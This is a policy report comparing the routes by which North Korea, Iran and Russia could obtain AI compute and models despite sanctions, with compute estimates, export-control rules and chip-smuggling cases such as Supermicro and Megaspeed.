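# How sanctioned states can obtain AI capability: hijacked computers compared with smuggled chips, rented servers, open weights and stolen weights

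## What does a state need for AI capability, and what do sanctions withhold?

A government has AI capability when it can run AI models, adapt them to its own tasks or build new ones. The United States and its allies try to keep that capability from several rival states, chiefly by limiting who may buy the specialised chips used to train and run models. North Korea, Iran and Russia face some of the broadest restrictions. Each can still try to obtain AI in five ways: smuggle the chips, rent them through intermediaries, download models that developers have published, steal or copy models that developers keep private, or break into other people's computers and use those. How the five compare depends on what the state lacks and which law restricts it.

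### The ingredients

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, which means processing power. Skilled people combine the three. A state content to use what others have invented needs less data and algorithmic work of its own, because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, already contain most of the data and much of the algorithmic work. Weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Such a state therefore needs chips, weights, some data for its own special tasks, people who can operate it all, and electricity.

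The chips are mostly processors called GPUs, and the American company Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Developers use them for research and to train and run models, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Users*. Because chips differ in computing power, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same compute.

A state can have most of these ingredients and still lack one. Weights, code and research papers cross borders as files, at almost no cost, and a country can train engineers at home. Chips are physical goods from a handful of makers, and a state that cannot buy them cannot copy them either. Chinese laboratories, for example, publish some of the strongest downloadable models in the world, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that only about 10 per cent of global compute has gone to China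 since 2022, compared with 72 per cent to the United States. North Korea, Iran and Russia have different shortages, but all three are short of chips.

Electricity is a constraint only for large clusters. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling. At that rate, a cluster of 30,000 needs nearly 50 megawatts, which would strain a weak grid and might make the site detectable by satellite. Sixteen GPUs need about 25 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply.

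### Building, adapting and running a model

How much compute a state needs depends almost entirely on which of three jobs it wants done. Pretraining builds a model from scratch by training it to predict enormous amounts of text. In current practice, a second stage, reinforcement learning, then teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with a modest amount of further training. Inference is running the model to get answers.

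A rule of thumb gives the proportions. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Training takes about six FLOP for every weight and every token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and inference takes about two:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × weights × tokens read and written

Pretraining a model with 70 billion weights, which is mid-sized today, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs just under 10^15 FLOP a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, so the job takes some 4.4 million GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour), or 2,000 GPUs for three months. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens of specialist text takes about 30 GPU-hours, or about four hours on eight GPUs. The first constraint on inference is memory. At one byte per weight, the model fills 70 of the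 80 gigabytes on a single H100, so one or two chips can run it. The largest downloadable models have a trillion weights or more and need about sixteen.

These figures are rough, especially for inference, where the hardware needed varies widely with use. A handful of GPUs serves a small team, while a service for a whole ministry, or thousands of automated agents working at once, can take hundreds or thousands of GPUs.

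Pretraining a frontier model takes far more hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that advanced models require tens of thousands of AI chips in a data centre. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 160,000 H100s three months at the same efficiency.

The newest evidence suggests a lower compute requirement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes the training that follows pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post whose writer thought the news weakened any plan that relies on monitoring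 large clusters. A reply to the post noted that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models. Even so, 10^26 FLOP is around 70 million GPU-hours, or 32,000 H100s running for three months. Anthropic is also one of the most skilled laboratories in the world, and a less practised team would probably need more compute for the same result.

The gap between 4.4 million GPU-hours and 30 matters a great deal for a sanctioned state, because obtaining somebody else's finished weights spares it nearly all of the compute, and much of the expertise, that went into making them.

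### Export controls and sanctions

Two bodies of law restrict what these states can buy. Export controls govern which goods and technology may move, and economic sanctions govern whom a company may deal with, according to Mondaq's *What Every Multinational Should Know About US Export Controls*. American law matters most because nearly all leading chips contain American technology.

Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US Commerce Control List, as the think tank IAPS explains in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. Whether a chip is covered depends on its measured performance. Anyone sending a covered chip to a restricted destination needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The requirement still applies after the chip is first exported, so a distributor in a third country who resells it also needs a licence. In guidance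 of 31 May 2026, the Bureau clarified that a firm counts as restricted wherever it operates if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

Comprehensive sanctions restrict all financial and commercial transactions with a country unless the government licenses them, whether the sale is of a chip, a month of cloud computing or a chatbot subscription. An older summary, Central Michigan University's *Export Control Regulations*, lists Iran and North Korea among the places under such sanctions, but it does not list Russia as a whole or China.

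The four countries therefore stand in different positions:

- **North Korea** is under comprehensive US restrictions and also under United Nations sanctions, which bind every member state, China and Russia included.
- **Iran** is under a comprehensive embargo that the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers, as the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security note.
- **Russia** is in between. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies "Russian Industry Sector Sanctions" to it, and many Russian banks, firms and officials are under sanctions by name. Whether an American company may sell a particular service to a particular Russian customer depends on both.
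- **China** is under export controls on chips and under sanctions against named firms and people, with no general ban on trade. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has considered licences for certain chips case by case. Applicants must list any remote users in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, among other places.

The restrictions on the four states look much more alike for chips alone. All four are in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. A 2023 rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips from China and Macau to the rest of that group, including Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply*.

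Renting computing capacity used to fall outside export controls. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a data centre abroad. This gap helped openly Iranian or North Korean customers far less, because sanctions already barred American providers from serving them.

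A new rule narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying significant compute to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power, at one data centre or across linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running that many for three months provides about a fortieth of 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore covers frontier pretraining but leaves plenty of compute for fine-tuning and a good deal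 of inference. Below the threshold, a sanctioned customer's main legal obstacle is sanctions law, which constrains providers outside the United States less, and to a degree that varies from case to case.

US export controls are lighter on models than on chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed a never-enforced control on the weights of certain closed models. The government can still restrict models case by case. In 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to transfer two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere, though IAPS found it unclear whether the requirement covered remote use as well as the weights.

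All of these laws depend on sellers knowing who their customers are. A front company is set up to hide a barred customer by buying or renting in its own name on that customer's behalf.

### Five routes

Three of the five routes supply compute. In smuggling, or diversion, a buyer acquires chips lawfully or under false pretences and sends them on to someone barred from having them. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. In renting, the chips stay where they are and the barred customer uses them over the internet, usually through an intermediary. IAPS cites reports that China could be remotely using the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its access to advanced compute by about 60 per cent. Nearly all such published figures are about China. The evidence for North Korea, Iran and Russia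 is far thinner, and the Chinese figures indicate how much the routes can supply but don't measure how much those three states have received.

Hijacking is the third source of compute. The state breaks into machines or cloud accounts, or steals the credentials for them, and uses them. It pays the owner nothing and keeps access until somebody notices.

The other two routes supply a trained model. Open weights are published by their developer for anyone to download, and the models can be powerful. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues described, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A state would have to steal or copy a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. Stealing the weights provides the model itself. Copying usually means distillation, which is training one's own model on another model's answers.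 Distillation transfers part of the original's ability and requires access to the original and compute for training.

A state needs compute to run a model, whether it downloads the weights or steals them. Even the trillion-weight model that is free to download needs about sixteen GPUs. A state therefore has to combine a way to get a model with a way to get compute, such as open weights on a smuggled server or stolen weights on rented chips. The exception is using a model that someone else runs, through a front company's subscription or a stolen account. The state then needs neither chips nor weights of its own, but it loses access if the provider cuts it off.

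### Four measures

Cost is what the state spends per unit of useful work, such as a GPU-hour. It includes the middleman's margin, seized shipments and wages. A state that hijacks computers pays no rent, but it still needs skilled intruders, who could be doing other work.

Scale is how much compute, or how capable a model, a route can provide. The usefulness of compute depends on how the chips are connected as well as how many there are. Pretraining needs chips that constantly exchange data over very fast links, so 1,000 GPUs scattered over 200 networks cannot replace 1,000 in one data center. The scattered GPUs may still work well for inference, where each machine can handle requests on its own.

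Detectability covers how likely a supplier, victim or government is to notice, when they notice, and what they learn. For example, a computer's owner may find an intrusion within hours but never learn who was behind it. Investigators may identify a smuggling network by name, but only years after the chips arrived.

Reliability is how long, and how predictably, the state can keep using what it has obtained. The damage from discovery depends heavily on what that is. A smuggled chip keeps working after the smuggler's arrest, until it breaks and nobody will service it, and no developer can recall a downloaded model. But the state can lose access to a rented or hijacked machine in the middle of a job.

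## What do North Korea, Iran and Russia already have, and what do they want AI for?

The three states want very different amounts of compute. Russia wants whole data centres, because its largest companies train their own language models. Iran wants a modest national cluster that foreigners cannot switch off. North Korea mainly wants tools for its hackers, police and weapons designers, and most of those tools run on a few chips.

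Evidence about all three countries is patchy. North Korea's income from theft is the best measured, because investigators can follow cryptocurrency on public ledgers. Information about chips comes mostly from official announcements, a few research papers and outside analysts' guesses. The only firm counts for Russia are about five years old.

### North Korea

North Korean AI research goes back at least to 1998 and Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (Kim, 2024) traces the work since then and notes that the country's secrecy makes it hard to assess. Much of what outsiders know comes from papers that North Korean scientists publish.

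The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank affiliated with South Korea's intelligence service, reviewed recent North Korean papers in a study dated 30 November 2025. It found researchers working on facial recognition, tracking multiple objects, lightweight voice synthesis and identifying accents, according to Particle.news' *South Korean Report*. They were trying to get more accuracy and speed out of limited hardware. The INSS found no sign that North Korea had deployed cutting-edge models, according to Parameter's *North Korea Uses NVIDIA GPUs to Advance AI Research*.

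Both outlets say the researchers used an Nvidia "GeForce RTX 2700", but Nvidia has never sold a card by that name. They probably meant the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018, with two digits swapped. If so, the card has 8 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of what an H100 has. That is plenty for recognising faces or imitating a voice, but it limits a language model to about seven billion weights at one byte each. The RTX 2070 is also well below the performance threshold for US controls on advanced chips. Selling one to North Korea is illegal only because sanctions ban almost all sales to the country, and a buyer in a third country can get one in a shop.

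An INSS follow-up in June 2026 came to a similar view. According to Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*, North Korea was using older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips for military, surveillance and cyber purposes, and could make some progress without advanced infrastructure. This evidence could miss the country's best equipment, because scientists who publish are unlikely to have it. A hacking unit with newer GPUs would have no reason to write a paper about them.

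North Korea's first known chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, appeared in October 2026 at an exhibition in Pyongyang. It answers questions on science and technology in Korean or English. Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company built it, according to an analysis of state television footage by 38 North, a think tank that monitors the country. 38 North thought the chatbot was more likely to use an American or Chinese open-weight model than one developed entirely in North Korea (Dunya News, *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition*, 2026). The developers did not disclose the hardware. An on-screen warning forbids political and "uncultured" questions and holds users responsible for any misuse, and a filter seems to screen queries before they reach the model. Most North Koreans have no access to the global internet and use a closed national network (Harrison Dupré, *North Korea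 Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot*, 2026), so a chatbot for them has to run on machines inside the country.

Claims about North Korea's AI weapons come almost entirely from state media. In May 2026 the official news agency KCNA reported a test of AI guidance in a tactical cruise missile (The Independent, 2026, *North Korea 'admits using artificial intelligence' in new missile test*). In October it announced an AI-equipped torpedo, the Zam-2.0, but released no images (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*). A South Korean lawmaker on the parliamentary defence committee made a more modest claim about the country's attack drones, saying they "likely have rudimentary AI" for recognising the shapes of targets (The Korea Daily, *Not just nukes*). That is believable, since a small chip on the drone is enough for the task. The missile guidance and the torpedo do not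 require a data centre either.

The clearest financial return on AI comes from hacking. North Korean hackers used deepfake videos of well-known cryptocurrency figures in a campaign of fake video calls that brought in more than $400 million over 18 months, according to *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* reports that experts at a South Korean conference said the state also uses generative AI to train hackers. The security firm Genians found that one hacking group, Kimsuky, has set up software for running models on its own machines, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026).

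North Korea can afford far more compute than anyone has seen it use. TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, reported in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (30 October 2026) that the country's hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the total. By far the largest, at the end of October 2026, took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes.

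The earlier record was the theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. It made up most of the $1.65 billion that North Korea stole in the first nine months of that year, according to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven governments run. The team put the total for all of 2024 at no less than $1.19 billion, counting only thefts it could attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty.

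The state receives much less than the thieves steal. The United States has helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of the Binance money, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). TRM Labs estimated that the thieves still held $2.4 billion, in assets that no issuer can freeze. The group responsible usually hands what it steals directly to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, a researcher told Greig's publication, so the launderers keep an unknown share. Weapons programmes also get priority for what is left.

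Even so, a tenth of that $2.4 billion, $240 million, would buy 8,000 H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each, or about 2,700 at three times that price. North Korea can also pay without a bank. The Monitoring Team found officials using stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of the dollar, to trade in military equipment and copper. The country also earns money from arms production for Russia's war, though the INSS expects that income to fade when the war does, according to Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea's surprising economic success will be short-lived, report suggests*.

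**Power and connections.** A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* said the obstacles were international exchange, internet access and high-performance hardware. Electricity can be another, depending on the size of the project. South Korean officials estimate that the North generates around 25 terawatt-hours a year for some 26 million people. A cluster of 30,000 H100s drawing 50 megawatts would use about 0.44 terawatt-hours a year, or nearly 2 per cent of that. The state could divert that much, but keeping the supply steady would be harder. 38 North expects the lack of large data centres to hamper the use of the most advanced models.

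Limited internet access is a smaller problem than it seems, because a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Many of the people who would use it are also already abroad. The Monitoring Team found North Korean IT workers in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 of them in China, where they take remote jobs under false identities. They have ordinary broadband and, through local helpers, ordinary bank accounts.

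The workers also need little computing power. If sixteen GPUs running a large open model could serve a hundred heavy users, 240 would serve all 1,500 workers in China and draw under 400 kilowatts. The sixteen-GPU figure is a guess, and the true number might be several times higher or lower.

### Iran

Iran has an official strategy to become one of the world's top ten AI powers by 2032, with AI contributing 12 per cent of its economic output. Early statements mentioned an investment of $20 billion, but the government had earmarked only $115 million by December 2025, according to *Smart drones and smuggled chips*, a report in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. Nvidia cannot sell to Iranian companies and the big American cloud providers block them, so buyers search grey markets, where they have paid three times the world price for GPUs.

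Those two figures set a rough ceiling on the number of GPUs Iran could buy. If an H100 costs $30,000 elsewhere and $90,000 in Iran, the whole $115 million would buy fewer than 1,300, with nothing left for servers, buildings, cooling or salaries. A cluster of that size could pretrain the previous section's 70-billion-weight model in about five months, but would need more than six years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Iran would have to spend a good part of the money on other things, so it would more likely end up with a few hundred modern GPUs. The earmarked sum may not include military money.

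Iran's government has promised a national GPU centre more than once. Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, first said it would open by 2025, and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics pointed out that nobody had explained which GPUs it would use. Later, apparently in the summer of 2025, Afshin told reporters that Iran had procured the necessary equipment and that a "GPU farm" would be running by late September, perhaps with a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, an article in the government newspaper Iran Daily, gives no number or model of chip.

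It is unclear whether the farm opened. The National's account of Iranian AI, written more than two months after the deadline, describes researchers who still depended on smuggled chips and "second-tier solutions", and does not mention a working national centre, which is weak evidence that the farm was late or small. It is also unclear what the 2026 war with the United States and Israel did to the equipment. A few hundred GPUs fill only a few dozen racks, which a government can split up and move, but the power and cooling they need are harder to hide or replace.

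Iran's power supply was already a problem for data centres before the war. Mohammed Soliman, a technology expert at the Middle East Institute, told The National that Iran has oil and gas but lacks the steady power, modern grid and cooling that large data centres need. He expected Iran to keep smuggling small batches of older chips while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy the newest ones directly.

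Along with the GPU centre, the government wants a national AI platform, a set of models and tools hosted inside the country. Afshin showed a prototype in March 2025 and stressed that it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. The plans include assistants that supply data to the president and ministers. A small private team also designed Rakhsh AI, a chatbot that uses natural Farsi, to run on Iran's domestic internet. Iran's main strength is its skilled people. One index cited by The National ranks it 15th in the world for AI research publications, though many graduates leave because there is little work for them.

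The clearest results reported so far are military. The Revolutionary Guards announced during war games that their drones had fired missiles that locked on to moving targets by themselves. Sources linked to the Guards say that two types of drone, the Ababil-5 and the Mohajer-6, now carry missiles with AI targeting, but have published no specifications. An Iranian military commentator told The National that AI also handles course corrections and coordinates swarms. These claims all come from interested parties, but target recognition on a drone is a well-understood technique that requires only a small chip.

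Iran uses AI for policing at home. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university to enforce the compulsory headscarf. Iranian hackers have used other people's models. Google said in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini chatbot among the state-backed hackers it had identified. They used it to research targets and software flaws and to write material for their campaigns. As long as it stays open, an account on a foreign service is more useful for such work than a national GPU cluster.

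### Russia

Russia is the only one of the three with companies that train large language models on an industrial scale. Sber, a state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat. Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine, makes YandexGPT and a popular voice assistant. Money is not a major obstacle for them. Sber alone made a net profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles (about $17 billion) in 2024, roughly 150 times what Iran had earmarked for AI.

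The last firm measurement of Yandex's and Sber's computing centres is the November 2021 TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard test. Yandex had three machines on it, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them. Sber had one with more than 700 A100s and an older one with 1,200 V100s. In the 16-bit arithmetic used in training, an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 and a V100 about an eighth as fast, so the five machines together equal about 1,600 H100s.

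Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and public records since then are sparse. Russia must have added chips, but nobody outside the country can say how many. Customs data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 point to one Indian exporter sending about 1,100 high-end servers in a few months, which would hold nearly 9,000 modern GPUs if every server were full. The two figures are incomplete, but together they suggest a stock of 2,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Other shipments could make the true number higher. Even 10,000 is less than a third of the 32,000 H100s needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months.

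Sber probably used newer hardware than its two listed machines to train the GigaChat model whose weights it published in November 2025. The model has 702 billion weights, of which about 36 billion are active for any one token, and only the active weights count towards the computation needed for training. If Sber trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that took around 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 million H100-hours. The two listed machines could have supplied this, but only with nearly eight months of uninterrupted work. Yandex reduced the computation it needed for one of its flagship models in early 2025 by starting from the published weights of Qwen, a Chinese model.

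The official target is far more ambitious. A presidential decree of February 2024 calls for the total power of Russian supercomputers to rise from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least one exaflop (10^18 operations a second) by 2030. The starting figure matches the sum of Russia's entries in the TOP500, so the government seems to be counting the same way. If so, the target, which is fourteen times higher, means about 22,000 H100-equivalents, drawing some 35 megawatts. If the chips sat in one place with fast links between them, they could deliver 10^26 FLOP in four and a half months, about a fifth of what xAI used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model.

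Russia has the electricity and many of the engineers it needs for AI, but it lacks a supplier of GPUs. Herman Gref, the head of Sber, acknowledged in 2023 that GPUs were the hardest hardware to replace. At the end of 2024, President Putin instructed the government and Sber to develop AI cooperation with China.

Outside the companies, Russia uses AI much as the other two states do, and with just as little compute. Moscow's police have used the city's facial-recognition cameras to detain protesters. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that it linked with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence. The malware sent requests to an open model on a public American hosting site and ran the commands that came back, so the hackers needed no GPU of their own.

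Weapons need one small chip each. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed in August 2026 to have found an Nvidia Jetson, a compact computer for running models on a device, in Russia's new S-71 cruise missile. Shilov (2026) observed in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that export controls cover AI accelerators but not hardware of this kind. That is true of the performance-based rules on advanced chips, though sales to Russia face wider limits. Kyiv thinks the chip may provide advanced AI functions, but its role is still unclear, according to גינזבורג (2026) in *ה-AI הגיע לטילים*. Ukraine is a party to the war, and finding a chip in the wreckage does not establish what software it ran.

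### Different shortages, and help from partners

All three states can already manage surveillance, drones and most hacking. They fall short on larger jobs, which differ in the kind of chip supply they need. Russia's laboratories need thousands of linked chips for months at a time, and losing them halfway through a training run would be expensive. Iran needs perhaps a thousand that will keep working through sanctions, blackouts and a severed internet connection, which is a reason to own them. A North Korean hacker who loses access to one machine loses little, because he can move to another the same day.

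A state can also buy a finished product instead of chips. A Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, trained software to spot military equipment on just 16 Nvidia A800 chips, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company then sold a satellite to Iran, which used it to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The American broadcaster CNBC broke the story, and Nvidia says it complied with export rules, according to Israel National News' *Nvidia chips linked to Iranian satellite intelligence targeting US forces* (2026). The 16 chips have about as much computing power as five H100s, and none of them had to enter Iran.

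North Korea may gain something similar from Russia. The two countries' education chiefs agreed in October 2026 to expand exchanges in AI (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*). Russia has too few GPUs to give many away, but it has engineers who know how to train a large model, and North Korea has few people with that experience.

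## How much can chip smuggling deliver, and at what price?

Smugglers have probably moved more than half a million H100-equivalents into China. The largest well-documented delivery to Russia was little more than 1 per cent of that, and no delivery of data-centre GPUs to Iran or North Korea has been publicly confirmed. The Chinese trade is still the best guide to how much smuggling can deliver to the other three, since it is the only one anybody has tried to measure.

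Most smuggled chips are first sold legally. A server maker sells to a company in a country that faces few restrictions, that company or one of its customers re-exports the goods, and a broker delivers them to the final buyer. According to a person quoted in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, shipments often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies, with false descriptions on the paperwork. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a lawyer, David Rybicki, who names Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the Maldives as typical stops on the way to Russia or China.

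Nvidia deals only with the first buyers in this chain. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

Sellers stop some orders. Gerut describes a case in which prosecutors allege that three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, about 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for export to China. A company's compliance checks ended the deal, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

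### Epoch AI's estimate for China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to count smuggled chips. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's. That would be enough for twenty clusters of 32,000 H100s, each able to deliver 10^26 FLOP in three months, but brokers have spread the chips among many buyers.

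Epoch AI estimated the flow from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it counted the chips in publicly alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The total was about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, because many were newer models that are faster than an H100. It then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised the result to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

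The scaling depends on the detection rate, the share of diverted compute that has been discovered. Nobody has measured this for chips, so Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, based on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects detection to be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the rate is still very uncertain. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, and a note gives 10 to 60.

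The estimate depends heavily on how much of the trade investigators and journalists have found. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the alleged cases arrived. If those are 60 per cent of the trade, the total is 250,000, but if they are only 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Varying this one assumption produces a range nearly as wide as Epoch AI's final range.

The second calculation starts with sellers inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of sellers by a plausible volume for each, usually between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

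Epoch AI blended the two results, giving more weight to the one based on cases. The blend has a narrower range than either result, which Epoch AI acknowledges is partly an effect of averaging two skewed distributions. The two results are also not fully independent, because several brokers appear in both sets of evidence.

Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its sellers on the CNAS method. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical seller sells, all three share the error.

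By Epoch AI's count, chip smuggling tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the growth came after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of chips into China over the next three months. Epoch AI does not say whether the growth will continue.

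### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the compute on Epoch AI's list of allegations. One involves people at Supermicro, a Californian server maker, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have so far confirmed only a small part of either case.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and outside contractor Ting-Wei Sun. They allege that the three conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, and used replica servers to satisfy American inspectors after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

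Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites press reports to identify the intermediary as OBON, a Bangkok company. He notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It is hard to believe that a little-known firm was running them there.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The plea establishes that there was a conspiracy, but not how many chips it moved. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly stated only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, though they also alleged that most of the intermediary's orders went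 there. Under Epoch AI's assumed mix of chips, $510 million corresponds to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, and the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

Megaspeed's case is less clear. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Much of its business was renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Nvidia checked the company's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 are the ones on Epoch AI's list.

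The missing chips may still have been in storage rather than smuggled. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, but Grunewald notes that it has not published a count. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. In Epoch AI's model, possibly none of the 50,000 chips went to China.

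In testimony on 3 December 2026, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible and was still investigating. He also said that Nvidia had come to suspect Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes, after which Nvidia's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang is hardly a neutral witness, since Nvidia earned billions from the sales.

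The no-sale list did not fully work either. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). That link does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed.

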